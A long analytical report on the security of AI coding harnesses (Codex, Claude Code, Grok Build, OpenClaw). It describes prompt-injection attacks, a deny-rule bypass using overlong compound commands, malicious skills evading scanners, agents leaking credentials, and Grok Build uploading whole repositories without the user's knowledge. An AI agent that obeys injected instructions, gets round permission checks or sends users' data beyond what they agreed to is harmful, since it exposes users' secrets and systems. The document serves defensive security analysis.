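OpenAI's staff have gone further than this page. Manifest's *ChatGPT Plus* reports that Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex and ChatGPT, said subscribers could use their accounts in a "flourishing set of other tools". He said Pi and OpenCode each accounted for about 5% of Codex traffic, so OpenAI evidently knows about this use and can measure it. Zed also lets people sign in with ChatGPT and use Zed's built-in agent with the same allowance they would get in Codex.

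OpenAI does restrict how subscribers use their plans. In August, some subscribers complained that their Codex allowances differed from other people's. Sottiaux replied that sharing or reselling a plan through sub2api, a tool that turns a subscription into an API for other people, triggers OpenAI's fraud controls (IT之家, *OpenAI 回应 Codex 使用限制*, 2026). According to the summary in *OpenAI Clarifies Codex Limits*, signing in through Pi or OpenCode does not trigger them. Both OpenAI and Google prohibit resale, but only OpenAI lets subscribers use a separate harness.

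OpenAI's written terms are less reassuring. The blogger ice-ice-bear (2026) points out that the consumer Terms of Use prohibit users from trying to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output". Read literally, this could cover any script that collects Codex's answers. A developer on OpenAI's forum argued in *Building a browser-to-Codex bridge via codex mcp-server* (2026) that OpenAI can't mean this, because it documents commands for that kind of use. The developer also found that the agreement for API customers allows extraction "as permitted through the Services". The developer's reading is sensible, but the consumer terms govern individual ChatGPT plans.

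OpenAI's help pages currently let people use their plans in Codex and in approved partner tools, and its staff also allow this in Pi, OpenCode and similar harnesses. OpenAI could withdraw the staff's permission without changing a contract. Manifest doubts that the offer will last, since a $20 plan appears to buy $100 to $200 worth of tokens.

That discount is at least as large as the estimated five-to-one discount on Claude subscriptions. OpenAI's policy is some evidence that a vendor can offer a large discount without requiring customers to use its own harness. The evidence isn't conclusive, because OpenAI may be accepting losses to win customers from Anthropic.

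### Banned for reverse engineering

Users of an open client are still subject to checks that OpenAI runs on its side. In October and November 2026, some of them lost their accounts or received warnings for reverse engineering software with Codex. Many people had begun using the tool Reverse Engineer Anything, which directs an AI agent to extract and read the software inside a device. They used it, for instance, to remove tracking from smart TVs or revive gadgets their manufacturers had abandoned.

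VPNLab's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026), which summarises reporting by 404 Media, describes three cases. On 12 October, a user said that OpenAI had banned their four-year-old account after they tried to use the tool with Codex. On 23 October, a user called log4j reported a ban that had cost about $500. log4j had been studying Samsung TVs and denied ever looking for vulnerabilities. In November, a developer received a "Cyber Abuse" warning after using Codex to review the security of their own code.

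OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni replied on 26 October that the blocks were "mostly accidental" and that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex. He blamed "difficult decision boundaries" and said a fix was coming. The November warning came a week later. OpenAI had not said how many accounts it had banned or whether the owners would get them back.

OpenAI has good reason to keep such a check where users can't remove it. Criminals also take software apart to find weaknesses, and they would delete a check that ran in the open client. But the client's source code doesn't help someone whom OpenAI has banned by mistake. It doesn't show which request caused the ban or how OpenAI's system classified it, and neither editing the client nor switching to Pi would restore the account.

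These mistakes especially affect people doing legitimate security work, because their requests resemble an attacker's. Matt Brown, a penetration tester (someone paid to break into systems to find their weaknesses), told 404 Media that he was buying hardware to run models himself. He said the big labs' rules "will randomly change without warning on the same model". He had recently used GLM 5.3, a model with published weights, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank.

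### What a security-minded user can change

| What the user wants to do | Antigravity on a Google plan | Codex on a ChatGPT plan |
|---|---|---|
| Read the harness's source code | No | Yes for the command-line client, no for the editor extension and web version |
| Add a sandbox or other control around it | Yes | Yes |
| Change or remove a built-in check | The terms prohibit modification | Yes, in the open client |
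| Use the plan in a separate harness | No | Yes in some, such as Pi and OpenCode |
| Change the vendor's server-side checks | No | No |

Suppose a researcher discovers that a harness approves a dangerous command because its filter misreads a quotation mark. In Codex, the researcher can find and correct the faulty line, then publish the fix for others to examine. In Antigravity, the researcher can report the behaviour to Google and run the program in a stricter sandbox in the meantime, but clause (b) prohibits altering the filter, even to improve security.

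Users who are free to repair Codex can also weaken it. They can delete the approval prompts from the open client or move to Pi, which has none, and OpenAI's staff have said that a ChatGPT plan works there. Google's rule gives more protection against this, because Google's client-side controls still apply when another program calls an unmodified copy of Antigravity. In `agy -p`, for example, Antigravity can't show an approval prompt, so it automatically rejects commands that need one. This is a safe default for an agent that runs unattended, though 新浪科技 found it inconvenient.

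Google's rule is harder to defend when users want stronger checks than Google provides. Google's earlier terms made users "solely responsible" for their agents' actions and for deciding which data and systems the agents could reach. An organisation with that responsibility may want to rewrite the permission system as well as sandbox the agent. To do that with Gemini, it has to give up the subscription discount and use an API key with a harness it can modify.

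## What outsiders found in Claude Code and Grok Build

Permission to repair a harness is of little use unless people outside the company can find out what is wrong with it. In 2026, outsiders found serious problems in two vendor harnesses that were closed at the time. Anthropic accidentally leaked Claude Code's source code, and a security firm that read it found a gap in the rules users write to protect themselves. xAI had no such leak, but a researcher recorded the internet traffic of its coding agent, Grok Build, and found that it was copying entire projects to the company's storage.

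### The leak and the takedowns

On 31 March, Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code with an internal debugging file. The file pointed to an archive of the full source code, about 500,000 lines in nearly 2,000 files, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). In *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, Jenkins (2026) writes that the security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed the leak because of the release's size, 59.8 MB. Shou posted a link, and within hours people had copied the code across GitHub, the main site for sharing software.

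Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach." The leak exposed the harness, including the permission checks and the programmers' comments on them, but not the model's weights or any customer data. Outsiders had reverse-engineered Claude Code before, because the finished program runs on users' machines, but the original code is much easier to study. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that an early version had exposed its code in a similar way in February 2025.

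Anthropic responded by sending GitHub a takedown notice under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which lets a copyright owner ask a website to remove infringing copies. It had already sent GitHub such a notice about Claude Code's research preview (Anthropic, 2025). The new notice named one repository and nearly 100 forks, which are copies made by other GitHub users. GitHub removed about 8,100 repositories because, as Ars Technica reported, Anthropic had alleged that most of the forks infringed as much as the original.

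Some of the 8,100 were legitimate forks of Anthropic's own public repository. Theo Browne's fork contained no leaked code, only his edit to a skill (a set of reusable instructions), according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, called the takedown an abuse of the DMCA. Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks* reports that Boris Cherny said the wider removals were "not intentional" and that Anthropic asked GitHub to limit them to the 96 forks it had listed.

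The takedowns did not get the code off the internet. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026), two developers rebuilt it within hours, and their version is still in circulation. The notices do little to deter someone who wants to steal passwords, but they give researchers at universities and large companies good reason to avoid the code, whatever protection the law gives to security research.

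### A limit on checking deny rules

On 2 April, two days after the leak, Adversa AI, a firm that sells security testing of AI systems, published *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* (2026). Claude Code enforces users' deny rules by splitting a compound command into its parts and checking each one. Adversa found that if a command had more than 50 parts, Claude Code skipped these checks and instead asked the user whether to run the command.

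Anthropic's engineers set the limit because checking very long commands had frozen the program's interface. They wrote in a comment that 50 was "generous", since legitimate users don't write commands that long. They also regarded asking the user as a safe fallback. That makes sense for commands a person types, but the model writes an agent's commands, and a prompt injection hidden in a downloaded project can lead it to produce a very long one that looks like an ordinary series of build steps.

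Adversa tried this with a rule against running a program that can send data over the network. Claude Code refused to run the program when it was the only step, but offered to run it when Adversa put it at the end of a long series of harmless steps.

Adversa is only partly right that the rules failed silently. In Adversa's test, Claude Code warned that there were "too many to safety-check individually" before asking for approval, but it did not mention that the user had prohibited one of them. A prompt is a poor substitute for a prohibition because users approve most prompts, and Adversa adds that automated runs may approve the command with nobody watching. SecurityWeek reports that the Claude model itself refused some obviously malicious commands in Adversa's tests, though Adversa expected that a better disguised one could get through.

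The leaked code also contained a newer, safer parser that checked the deny rules before giving up on a long command. Anthropic had not turned it on in the public release, so an outsider could hardly have learned about it by using the product.

The evidence for the flaw goes beyond Adversa's account, because the leaked code contains both the limit and the comment explaining it, as Briefly's *Claude Code bypasses safety rule if given too many commands* describes. Adversa's broader argument, that vendors will cut security checks to save money because the checks use tokens, is weaker. Its own proposed remedy compares a command with the deny rules by "cheap string matching", which needs no model. Adversa also has a commercial interest in its conclusions, one of which is that adversarial testing of agents, its own business, "is not optional".

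The date of Anthropic's fix is harder to establish. On 4 April, Adversa added a note that Anthropic had "seemingly fixed" the flaw in version 2.1.90, based on the phrase "parse-fail fallback deny-rule degradation" in the release notes. But in the full notes, reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.90*, that phrase appears in a line about PowerShell, the Windows command shell. Adversa had found the flaw in the checks for Bash, a shell used mostly on macOS and Linux. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) also dates version 2.1.90 to 1 April, the day before Adversa published. Anthropic may have found the flaw itself once the code was public, or fixed a related one.

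Anthropic kept fixing the same checks afterwards. On 9 April, it fixed a flaw that let compound Bash commands skip mandatory approval prompts, and another that made some deny rules prompt the user instead of blocking the command. On 17 April, it fixed deny rules that missed a command when another program started it. Classmethod (2026) lists many more fixes to permission checks in a July release. None of the release notes from 1 to 18 April clearly describes Adversa's case. Customers could have repeated Adversa's test on each new version, but they could not look up the change in the code, which an open harness such as Codex would have allowed.

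### What Grok Build uploaded

Grok Build is xAI's coding agent. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is now part of SpaceX and also uses the name SpaceXAI. *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (cereblab, 2026) examined version 0.2.93 in July 2026 without its source code.

cereblab routed the program's traffic through a proxy on the same computer. Encryption normally hides such traffic, but cereblab had set the computer to trust the proxy's certificate, so the proxy could decrypt each request, record it and pass it on. Grok Build accepted that certificate instead of insisting on xAI's own. The test projects contained fake passwords and other unique markers, so that cereblab could trace anything in the traffic back to a particular file.

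When Grok Build read a `.env` file, it sent the passwords in it to the model unredacted. Any cloud agent sends the files it reads to a model, but Grok Build also uploaded an archive containing the same passwords to xAI's storage.

In a second test, cereblab measured how much else Grok Build uploaded. The test repository held 12 GB of random data, which can't be compressed, and the agent never read it. Over the session, Grok Build sent about 192 KB to the model in five requests and 5.10 GiB to storage, about 27,800 times as much. The storage uploads went out in 73 chunks of roughly 75 MB and were still running when cereblab stopped recording. They continued after the account had reached its limit for using the model, so they can't have been necessary for answering the user.

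The volume strongly suggested that Grok Build was uploading whole projects, and another test confirmed it. cereblab planted a marked file in a real project and told Grok Build to reply "OK" without opening anything. Grok Build still uploaded the project as a git bundle, a single file that contains a repository and its history. cereblab unpacked the captured bundle and found the marked file and every earlier version of the project. A second project gave the same result. Uploading the history is especially risky because it can contain passwords that developers have since deleted.

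Turning off the "Improve the model" setting did not stop the program from collecting a user's data. As the security news site The Hacker News (unrelated to the Hacker News forum) explains, the setting controls only whether xAI trains on that data.

cereblab was careful about the limits of these tests. They did not show that xAI trained on the code, and they did not cover files that the developer had told git to ignore. An early draft had even concluded that the large uploads were failing. It relied on a tool that watched only one process and missed the separate one doing the uploading. Another user, wetlink, found 339 queued uploads in Grok Build's logs on a second machine, including some from a session that covered the user's entire home directory. wetlink also had to correct a claim about which settings turned the uploads off. Both were working out the design of a closed program from its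 behaviour, and such mistakes are easy to make.

Grok Build appears to have been unusual. The Hacker News reports that in cereblab's comparison, Claude Code and Codex uploaded no repository. Gemini uploaded none while idle, but hit a usage limit before finishing a realistic task. A year earlier, Pye had used the same technique on seven coding tools in *What data do coding agents send, and where to?* In one test with default settings, Claude Code sent almost a thousand requests containing usage data, totaling only 2.4 MB. Codex contacted a single OpenAI address.

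### xAI's explanation and the open release

Hyrax's *Grok Build CLI Uploaded Your Entire Git Repo to xAI* (2026) dates cereblab's first publication to 10 July. By 13 July, the same version of Grok Build had stopped uploading because xAI's server was now sending it a setting that disabled uploads. cereblab tested it six more times and recorded no uploads.

xAI gave its explanation on X instead of issuing a security advisory. It said it had never stored code from business teams with zero data retention, and that consumers could use the command `/privacy` to turn off retention and delete earlier data. When cereblab tested that command, it affected what xAI kept but not what the program sent. Musk said that keeping some data helped with debugging. He also promised that everything users had uploaded would be "completely and utterly deleted", which outsiders can't check by inspecting the program.

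xAI later said it had turned off default retention for all users from 12 July. It also said it had respected the choice of anyone who disabled data upload, which is hard to reconcile with cereblab's results unless xAI meant a different setting from "Improve the model". The Hacker News noted that xAI had still not explained why it collected whole repositories, how long it kept them or how many people were affected.

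Gergely Orosz writes in *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the uploads "concerning" on X, and that Musk replied a few hours later by promising to publish Grok Build's code. xAI published the code on 15 July under the Apache 2.0 licence, which OpenAI also uses for Codex.

In *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, Willison (2026) counted 844,530 lines of code. The same day, with help from Claude Code, he found remnants of the upload system, including a function that now only returned an error. The release was clearly hurried. The engineer Elliot Arledge reported that its tests failed to compile, with more than 190 errors. After he fixed them, 24,663 tests passed and 28 failed.

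xAI has kept control of the project's development. According to Amplifying, it does not accept contributions from outsiders, and the README in SpaceXAI's *Grok Build* explains that the company periodically copies the code from its internal repository. Outsiders who fix a fault can therefore publish their own version, but they can't submit the fix to xAI's.

### Whether publication helps attackers

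Source code and traffic recordings reveal different things. Recording Claude Code's traffic would probably never have exposed the limit on deny rules, because a tester would have had to guess that Claude Code treats a command with 51 parts differently from one with 50. Orosz argues that secret uploads would be visible in an open harness such as Codex, and Grok Build's source code would indeed have shown that it could upload a project. But xAI's server decided whether it did, so only the traffic showed that the same version uploaded projects on one day and not on another.

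Researchers can also find faults in permission checks without source code. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) describes another flaw in Claude Code's deny rules that was public in February, before the leak. Claude Code could read a prohibited file through a symbolic link, a kind of shortcut to it. Anthropic fixed the flaw through automatic updates.

Still, source code does help attackers. Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium told SecurityWeek that the leak gave useful insight into how Claude Code enforces permissions, though it was not a "foolproof roadmap to exploitation". She also warned that criminals could build convincing imitations that install malware. Roy Paz of LayerX Security told Nolan that details of Anthropic's internal systems could help skilled attackers get around its safeguards. The limit on deny rules supports their concern, because anyone reading the code could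 see the exact number. Adversa then published a working demonstration, with advice on what to do "until Anthropic deploys a fix."

Adversa answers with Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century cryptography rule that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. A deny rule that fails once an attacker knows a number does not meet that standard. But the principle is advice for designing a system, and it doesn't imply that publishing a badly designed one is safe. Users of such a system are probably worse off right after a leak than they were before it.

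Over a longer period, publication seems more likely to help them. The faults exist whether or not the code is public, and publication lets defenders look for them too. Adversa found one in only two days. SecurityWeek reported no attacks that used the flaw, although victims of password theft often never learn how the thief got in. OpenAI has kept Codex's client open while competing with closed products, so it evidently considers the risk acceptable. A planned release is better than a leak because the vendor can review the code first and the licence lets outsiders publish corrections. xAI gave its users the licence, but it rushed to publish in one day, which left little time for a review.

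### Whether inspection was enough

xAI stopped Grok Build's uploads after outsiders inspected the tool and publicized what they found, and Anthropic fixed Claude Code's permission checks. Neither fix required an outsider to supply a modified copy. Central control of the software also made the response faster. xAI changed a setting on its server, which protected even people who had never heard of the problem, and Claude Code's automatic updates can do much the same.

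But both outcomes depended on the vendor's willingness to act. Anthropic had no reason to want deny rules to fail, but xAI had built the upload system on purpose, and Musk defended keeping some of the data. Users can't count on a company to remove a feature it considers useful, or to keep it out. The Hacker News cites an analysis of a later version of Grok Build, 0.2.99, which found that the upload code was still present and only a server setting kept it off.

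Users could partly protect themselves without changing either program. For Claude Code, Adversa recommended restricting what the agent could reach and watching for unusual outgoing connections. A sandbox could also have blocked the upload of stolen passwords.

Grok Build was harder to contain from outside. In the 12 GB test, it sent its uploads to the same internet address as its model requests, so a filter that checks only the destination's name could not have blocked one without the other. Running it in a container with only the necessary files would have limited the damage. wetlink also found a setting in Grok Build's configuration file that blocked uploads of whole repositories, even when other settings would have forced them on. This gave users the control they needed, but only after someone had discovered the uploads and tested the setting.

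The right to run a corrected version would have helped most in the Claude Code case. Adversa's simplest suggestion was a one-line change that would make Claude Code refuse an overlong command instead of asking about it. Under an open licence, a company could have made that change on 2 April, but Claude Code's users had to wait for Anthropic. Users of Grok Build have had this right since 15 July, and a commenter on cereblab's post has announced a community build meant to keep secrets from reaching xAI. Even then, the files the agent reads will still go to whichever company runs the model.

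Maintaining a corrected version takes continual work. Anthropic published 17 versions of Claude Code between 1 and 18 April, and several of them fixed permission checks. Anyone running a modified copy would have had to merge those fixes themselves to get them. A developer who fixed one flaw and then stopped updating could soon have been less safe than someone who left automatic updates on. Few individuals would keep up, so the right to modify is mainly useful to organisations with their own security staff and to volunteers who maintain a version for everyone else.

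## OpenClaw: the security record of an independent harness

OpenClaw is a hard test of whether people outside the model companies can keep a harness safe. For its first months one person made all its releases, it had no security team, and researchers found hundreds of flaws in it. Its open licence let outsiders fix many of them. Some of the failures would have affected any agent with the same powers, so not all of this record counts against independent harnesses.

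### An assistant with its user's access

Peter Steinberger released the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025. A program called the gateway runs continuously on the user's computer or a server. It takes instructions from about 15 messaging services, sends them to whichever model the user has chosen and carries out the model's tool calls.

Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) listed sending email, scheduling appointments, shopping, and reading and writing files among OpenClaw's uses. People gave it the access it needed for these tasks. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, maintainer Josh Lehman said his agents work while he plays with his three small children.

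A US non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, now maintains the project with a small paid staff and many volunteers. When OpenClaw announced the foundation, it named the University of Michigan as the largest donor and OpenAI as another major donor. Steinberger works at OpenAI and still makes the project's main technical decisions. OpenClaw runs with any company's models, but it is less independent than when he built it alone.

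### One click to lose control

The first widely reported flaw became public just after the project took its current name. Users manage the gateway through a web page, which stores a token that authorises them to control it. The page took the gateway's address from the link that opened it and connected without checking it. If a user clicked a link containing the address of an attacker's server, the page would send the token there, and the attacker could then take over the real gateway. Keeping the gateway off the internet did not fully protect it, because the user's own browser sent the token out.

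Researchers at the security firm depthfirst found the flaw in late January, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*. Steinberger released a fix on 30 January. Three days later, The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) gave the flaw's severity as 8.8 out of 10. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), includes a 3 February assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which listed a demonstration of the attack but no real attacks and rated the potential impact as total.

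### Hundreds of advisories

Many more flaws followed. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classifies the 470 security advisories (notices that describe a flaw) from 31 January to 15 April. A coordinated audit produced the first 73. Another 150 came in the last 12 days of February, while the maintainers were still merging fixes for the first batch.

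| Part of OpenClaw | What it does | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | Sign in users and link the other parts | 121 |
| Messaging channels | Receive messages and check who sent them | 119 |
| Command policy | Decides which commands may run | 77 |
| Tool dispatch | Passes the model's requests to the shell, files and browser | 69 |
| Sandbox boundary | Confines the tools when the sandbox is on | 39 |
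| Plug-ins and skills | Add instructions and code from other people | 28 |
| Other parts | Include the model's context, with 11 advisories | 17 |

The messaging flaws arose because each of the 15 connections did its own checking, and because OpenClaw recognised approved senders by details that people can change on the messaging platform. The command policy judged a command by its text, although there are many ways to write the same command. Claude Code's deny rules had a similar problem.

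Suwansathit and colleagues concluded that OpenClaw's deeper problem was that each part had its own rules for what to trust. They showed that an attacker could combine three flaws, each rated only moderate or high, to run commands on the user's machine without signing in. Fixing flaws one at a time does little to prevent such combinations.

Steinberger thinks the numbers make OpenClaw look worse than it is. In a post for OpenClaw, he wrote that the project had received 1,309 reports by 30 April, published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. It had rejected 95 of the 109 reports that claimed a critical flaw. Some people had reported "the agent runs commands" as a vulnerability, although users install OpenClaw to run commands.

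But the project decides which reports are valid. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, a prompt injection counts as a vulnerability only if it also gets past a policy, sign-in or sandbox check, and the default of running commands without asking doesn't count. Both exclusions make sense for a program designed to serve one trusted person, but they mean the advisories mostly leave out prompt injection, the standard attack on agents.

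### Gateways on the open internet

Some people put their gateways on the internet, where strangers could find them. In March, OpenClaw fixed a flaw that could let a malicious web page take control of a gateway by using its owner's identity. SOUL.md's newsletter about the project, *The patch shipped today. 40,000 instances are still exposed* (2026), reported the fix the day it was released. The figure of 40,000 probably overstates the danger from this flaw, which affected only gateways that relied on a separate proxy to sign people in.

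*ASTELD* (2026), a paper that proposes a way to classify agents, reports larger figures: more than 500,000 copies of OpenClaw exposed to the internet, over 30,000 with material security risks, and over 15,000 that attackers could take over through known flaws. These figures come from two sources, so it isn't safe to conclude that 3% of exposed copies were easy to take over. Even 15,000 is a large number, because each copy may hold its owner's email password.

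The project at first treated exposure as the user's responsibility. An early copy of OpenClaw's *Security Policy* excluded it, along with prompt injection, from the reports the project wanted. The software now does more to limit exposure. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, the gateway accepts connections only from its own machine by default, and users can open it to others only if they have set up a working sign-in method.

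### Malicious skills

Anyone can publish skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry. OpenClaw loads a skill's instructions into the model's context as if the user had approved every line. In early February, the firm Koi Security examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found that 341, about 12%, were malicious.

The usual command checks don't necessarily stop malicious skills. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a skill that delivered malware in two stages by instructing the model, without going through OpenClaw's command policy. GitLab's *GHSA-3vvq-q2qc-7rmp* (2026) records that OpenClaw could also install a plug-in from the ClawHub registry without verifying that the files were intact.

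The maintainers responded by adding scanners. OpenClaw's blog index lists partnerships with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, and later with NVIDIA and Tencent. NVIDIA's scanner looks for hidden instructions, and each skill now has a card describing what it does and where it came from.

Scanners have both flagged legitimate skills and missed malicious ones. OpenClaw closed more than 700 moderation cases in one month, and about 460 were appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly flagged. The security firm Trail of Bits got malicious skills past ClawHub's detector. It also evaded Cisco's skill scanner and all three scanners used by skills.sh, a different directory, so the weakness isn't unique to OpenClaw. Scanners probably stop careless attackers, but a skill that passes may still be dangerous.

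### Repairs by outsiders

Anyone could read OpenClaw's code and propose a correction, and many people did. AISLE, a company that sells AI-based security analysis, found and helped fix 15 flaws, about a fifth of the advisories published by mid-February. *Eight Critical Bugs, One Day* (oolong-tea-2026) recounts how a researcher called coygeek filed eight bugs in one day in March, each with a fix. All eight had severity scores of at least 9 out of 10. Those scores call for some caution because the project rejects many critical reports, but a report that comes with a fix is much more useful to a small team than one without.

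*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) examined all 602 advisories that OpenClaw had published by 15 May and found code fixes for 472 of them. The other 130 may also have fixes that the researchers couldn't trace.

Some repairs changed the design. In one case, the agent could alter security settings that only its owner should control, because OpenClaw's list of forbidden changes was incomplete. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) records that the maintainers replaced that list with a short list of permitted changes and made the gateway reject everything else. If the new list omits a change that should be allowed, a user may be annoyed, but the agent doesn't gain power.

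The blogger jcmunera reports that in February the project took on a security adviser, Jamieson O'Reilly, who runs the security firm Dvuln and had earlier demonstrated problems with OpenClaw.

Other developers have built protections around OpenClaw or alternatives to it. NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs it in a sandbox that allows connections only to approved internet addresses and makes most of the disk read-only, according to NVIDIA's *What Is the Simplest Way to Add Privacy and Security Controls* (2026). SecureClaw, which SecurityWeek covered, runs 55 automated checks on a user's installation, though one of its developers, Polyakov, acknowledged that it doesn't solve prompt injection. NanoClaw is a smaller alternative that isolates agents in containers from the start.

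However, a new version is not automatically safer. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tested a variant called QClaw, and 113 of 205 attacks on it succeeded.

When users choose an OpenAI model, OpenClaw now runs the agent loop through Codex, OpenAI's harness, by default. Steinberger writes that this makes Codex's controls available, including one that reviews individual actions. An independent harness can therefore wrap a vendor's harness and keep the vendor's safety checks, if the vendor allows it.

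### Whether users became safer

The best evidence of improvement is an audit that Trail of Bits completed in September under OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a programme that helps open-source projects find and fix flaws. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical. OpenClaw fixed all that needed action. The advisories up to mid-April had included at least nine critical flaws.

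The auditors still found that permissions did not always carry over when an agent's request took several steps, and that OpenClaw sometimes checked one resource and then acted on another. These problems resemble the scattered trust decisions that Suwansathit and colleagues had criticised in the spring. The maintainers had fixed hundreds of individual flaws but had not entirely removed their cause.

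These figures count flaws and fixes, not break-ins. Steinberger wrote in his post that the number of incoming reports had dropped significantly. The software may have improved, but the project had also published clearer rules about what it would reject, which would discourage weak reports. Fixes also protect only the people who install them. Attackers could take over thousands of copies through known flaws, which suggests that many owners had not updated or had set up their gateways badly.

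The defaults are also still permissive. OpenClaw's sandbox is off until the user turns it on, although it is strict once running and blocks network access by default. By default, commands run directly on the gateway's machine without approval prompts. Version 2.0, released at the end of August, added shared cloud sessions (Pogorelec, 2026, *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*) and made installation easier, but it left the sandbox off by default.

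Steinberger told GitHub that it is hard to balance convenience with a safe default, and the maintainers received complaints when they restricted which files the agent could reach. He is less convincing about *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He objected that the researchers had disabled guardrails and given the agents broad shell access with no sandbox, then presented the results as what ordinary users get. Disabling guardrails makes the test less representative, but under the current defaults ordinary users also have no sandbox, and their agents can run shell commands without asking.

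### Which failures came from independence

OpenClaw did not have enough staff to handle its security reports. It became famous before it had a mature process for handling them, and its early policy offered no bounties because it had no budget for them. Steinberger wrote that handling five advisories a year had been annoying, but that fifteen a day "breaks the process." An established vendor would normally have had staff for this work. Funding has since fixed part of the problem, with much of the money coming from large companies that use OpenClaw or sell models to its users.

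Reaching users is a more lasting problem. OpenClaw's maintainers can't switch off a faulty feature on users' machines the way xAI did with Grok Build's uploads. They also have no complete list of users to warn, because people can install OpenClaw without an account. Companies that run their own versions have to merge the fixes themselves, and Steinberger told GitHub that many companies maintain their own copy of a project without contributing anything back.

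Anthropic's and Google's restrictions on OpenClaw users didn't fill this gap, since a copy with known flaws could still use an API key.

Developers with a customer list don't always warn their customers either. xAI issued no security advisory about Grok Build's uploads, while OpenClaw had published 535 advisories by the end of April. A count of advisories partly measures how open a developer is, so a closed product with fewer advisories than OpenClaw doesn't necessarily have fewer flaws.

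Prompt injection has little to do with who publishes the harness. MITRE (2026), a non-profit that catalogues attacks, investigated OpenClaw in February and found that web pages, messages and skills could carry instructions that the agent would follow. It added that people had already demonstrated or used all the techniques elsewhere.

Perplexity's Comet, a browser with an AI assistant, had the same weakness. Trail of Bits found four prompt-injection techniques that could make the assistant leak private data from a user's Gmail, some of which used text disguised as a security mechanism or a system instruction. Comet isn't an exact match for a coding harness, but a company controls its code, and its assistant, which could read both private mail and hostile web pages, was still vulnerable. Under OpenClaw's rules, an attack that relied only on prompt injection would not have counted as a vulnerability.

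OpenClaw's features explain much of the rest. The gateway and the messaging channels account for just over half of the 470 advisories, and a vendor connecting an agent to 15 messaging services would have needed to get the same checks right. The vendor might have tested those checks better before release, or supported fewer services.

OpenClaw chose its permissive defaults, but they differ less from a vendor's than its reputation suggests. Both OpenClaw's sandbox and Claude Code's are optional. The larger difference is in approvals. Claude Code now starts interactive terminal sessions in auto mode, while OpenClaw has since added an auto mode that users have to turn on.

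## Experiments that change the harness and keep the model

We can't tell from OpenClaw's flaws whether the same model would have been safer in another harness. To find out, researchers run one model in several harnesses on identical tasks and count how often it causes harm. Several teams did this in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. In one experiment, attacks on the same model were four times as likely to succeed in one harness as in another. In a much larger experiment, the choice of harness made almost no difference.

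### One model in three independent harnesses

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) contains 128 cases in which a user asks for something harmless, but an attacker has hidden an instruction in a file, message or other material the agent needs. The cases cover six stages of an agent's use: setting up the harness, adding skills or plug-ins, routine work, saving memories, taking consequential actions such as payments, and recovering from an incident. Agents worked in a sealed environment with imitation services. Each pairing of a model and a harness went through every case three times, for 384 runs per pairing. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the attacker achieved their aim.

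The team tested six models in 14 pairings. The harnesses were OpenClaw, Hermes and Nanobot, all independent, and four models ran in all three.

| Model | Attack success in OpenClaw | In Hermes | In Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.0% | 65.4% | 37.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 65.6% | 55.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 14.8% | 26.8% |

With GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, attacks succeeded in about 210 of the 384 runs in OpenClaw and about 48 in Nanobot. The agent finished the user's task in 92.9% of runs in Nanobot, against 95.3% in OpenClaw, so fewer completed tasks don't explain Nanobot's lower attack rate. In OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 pointed out a specific risk in 92.2% of runs, which means that in at least 46.9% of runs it pointed out a risk and the attack still succeeded.

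Bai and colleagues suggest that the harnesses give the model different information about where material came from and who authorised an action. In one case, GLM-5.2 released newly replaced credentials in OpenClaw but refused the same request in Nanobot. The researchers acknowledge that individual runs like this can't prove the cause.

No harness was safest for every model. Someone who chose Nanobot for its results with GLM-5.2 and then switched to MiniMax M3 would have been safer with Hermes. The OpenClaw version tested was from March, and its maintainers have fixed many flaws since.

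The main limitation of these results for the dispute over vendors' control is that the team tested no vendor harness. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ran only in OpenClaw, where attacks succeeded 75.6% and 47.7% of the time, respectively. The vendors' own harnesses, Codex and Claude Code, might have protected them better or worse.

### Ten safety mechanisms in 40 harnesses

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) began *HarnessSecurity-Bench* by surveying 40 coding harnesses, 27 of which they classed as open-source and 13 as closed. They sorted the safety features they found into ten mechanisms.

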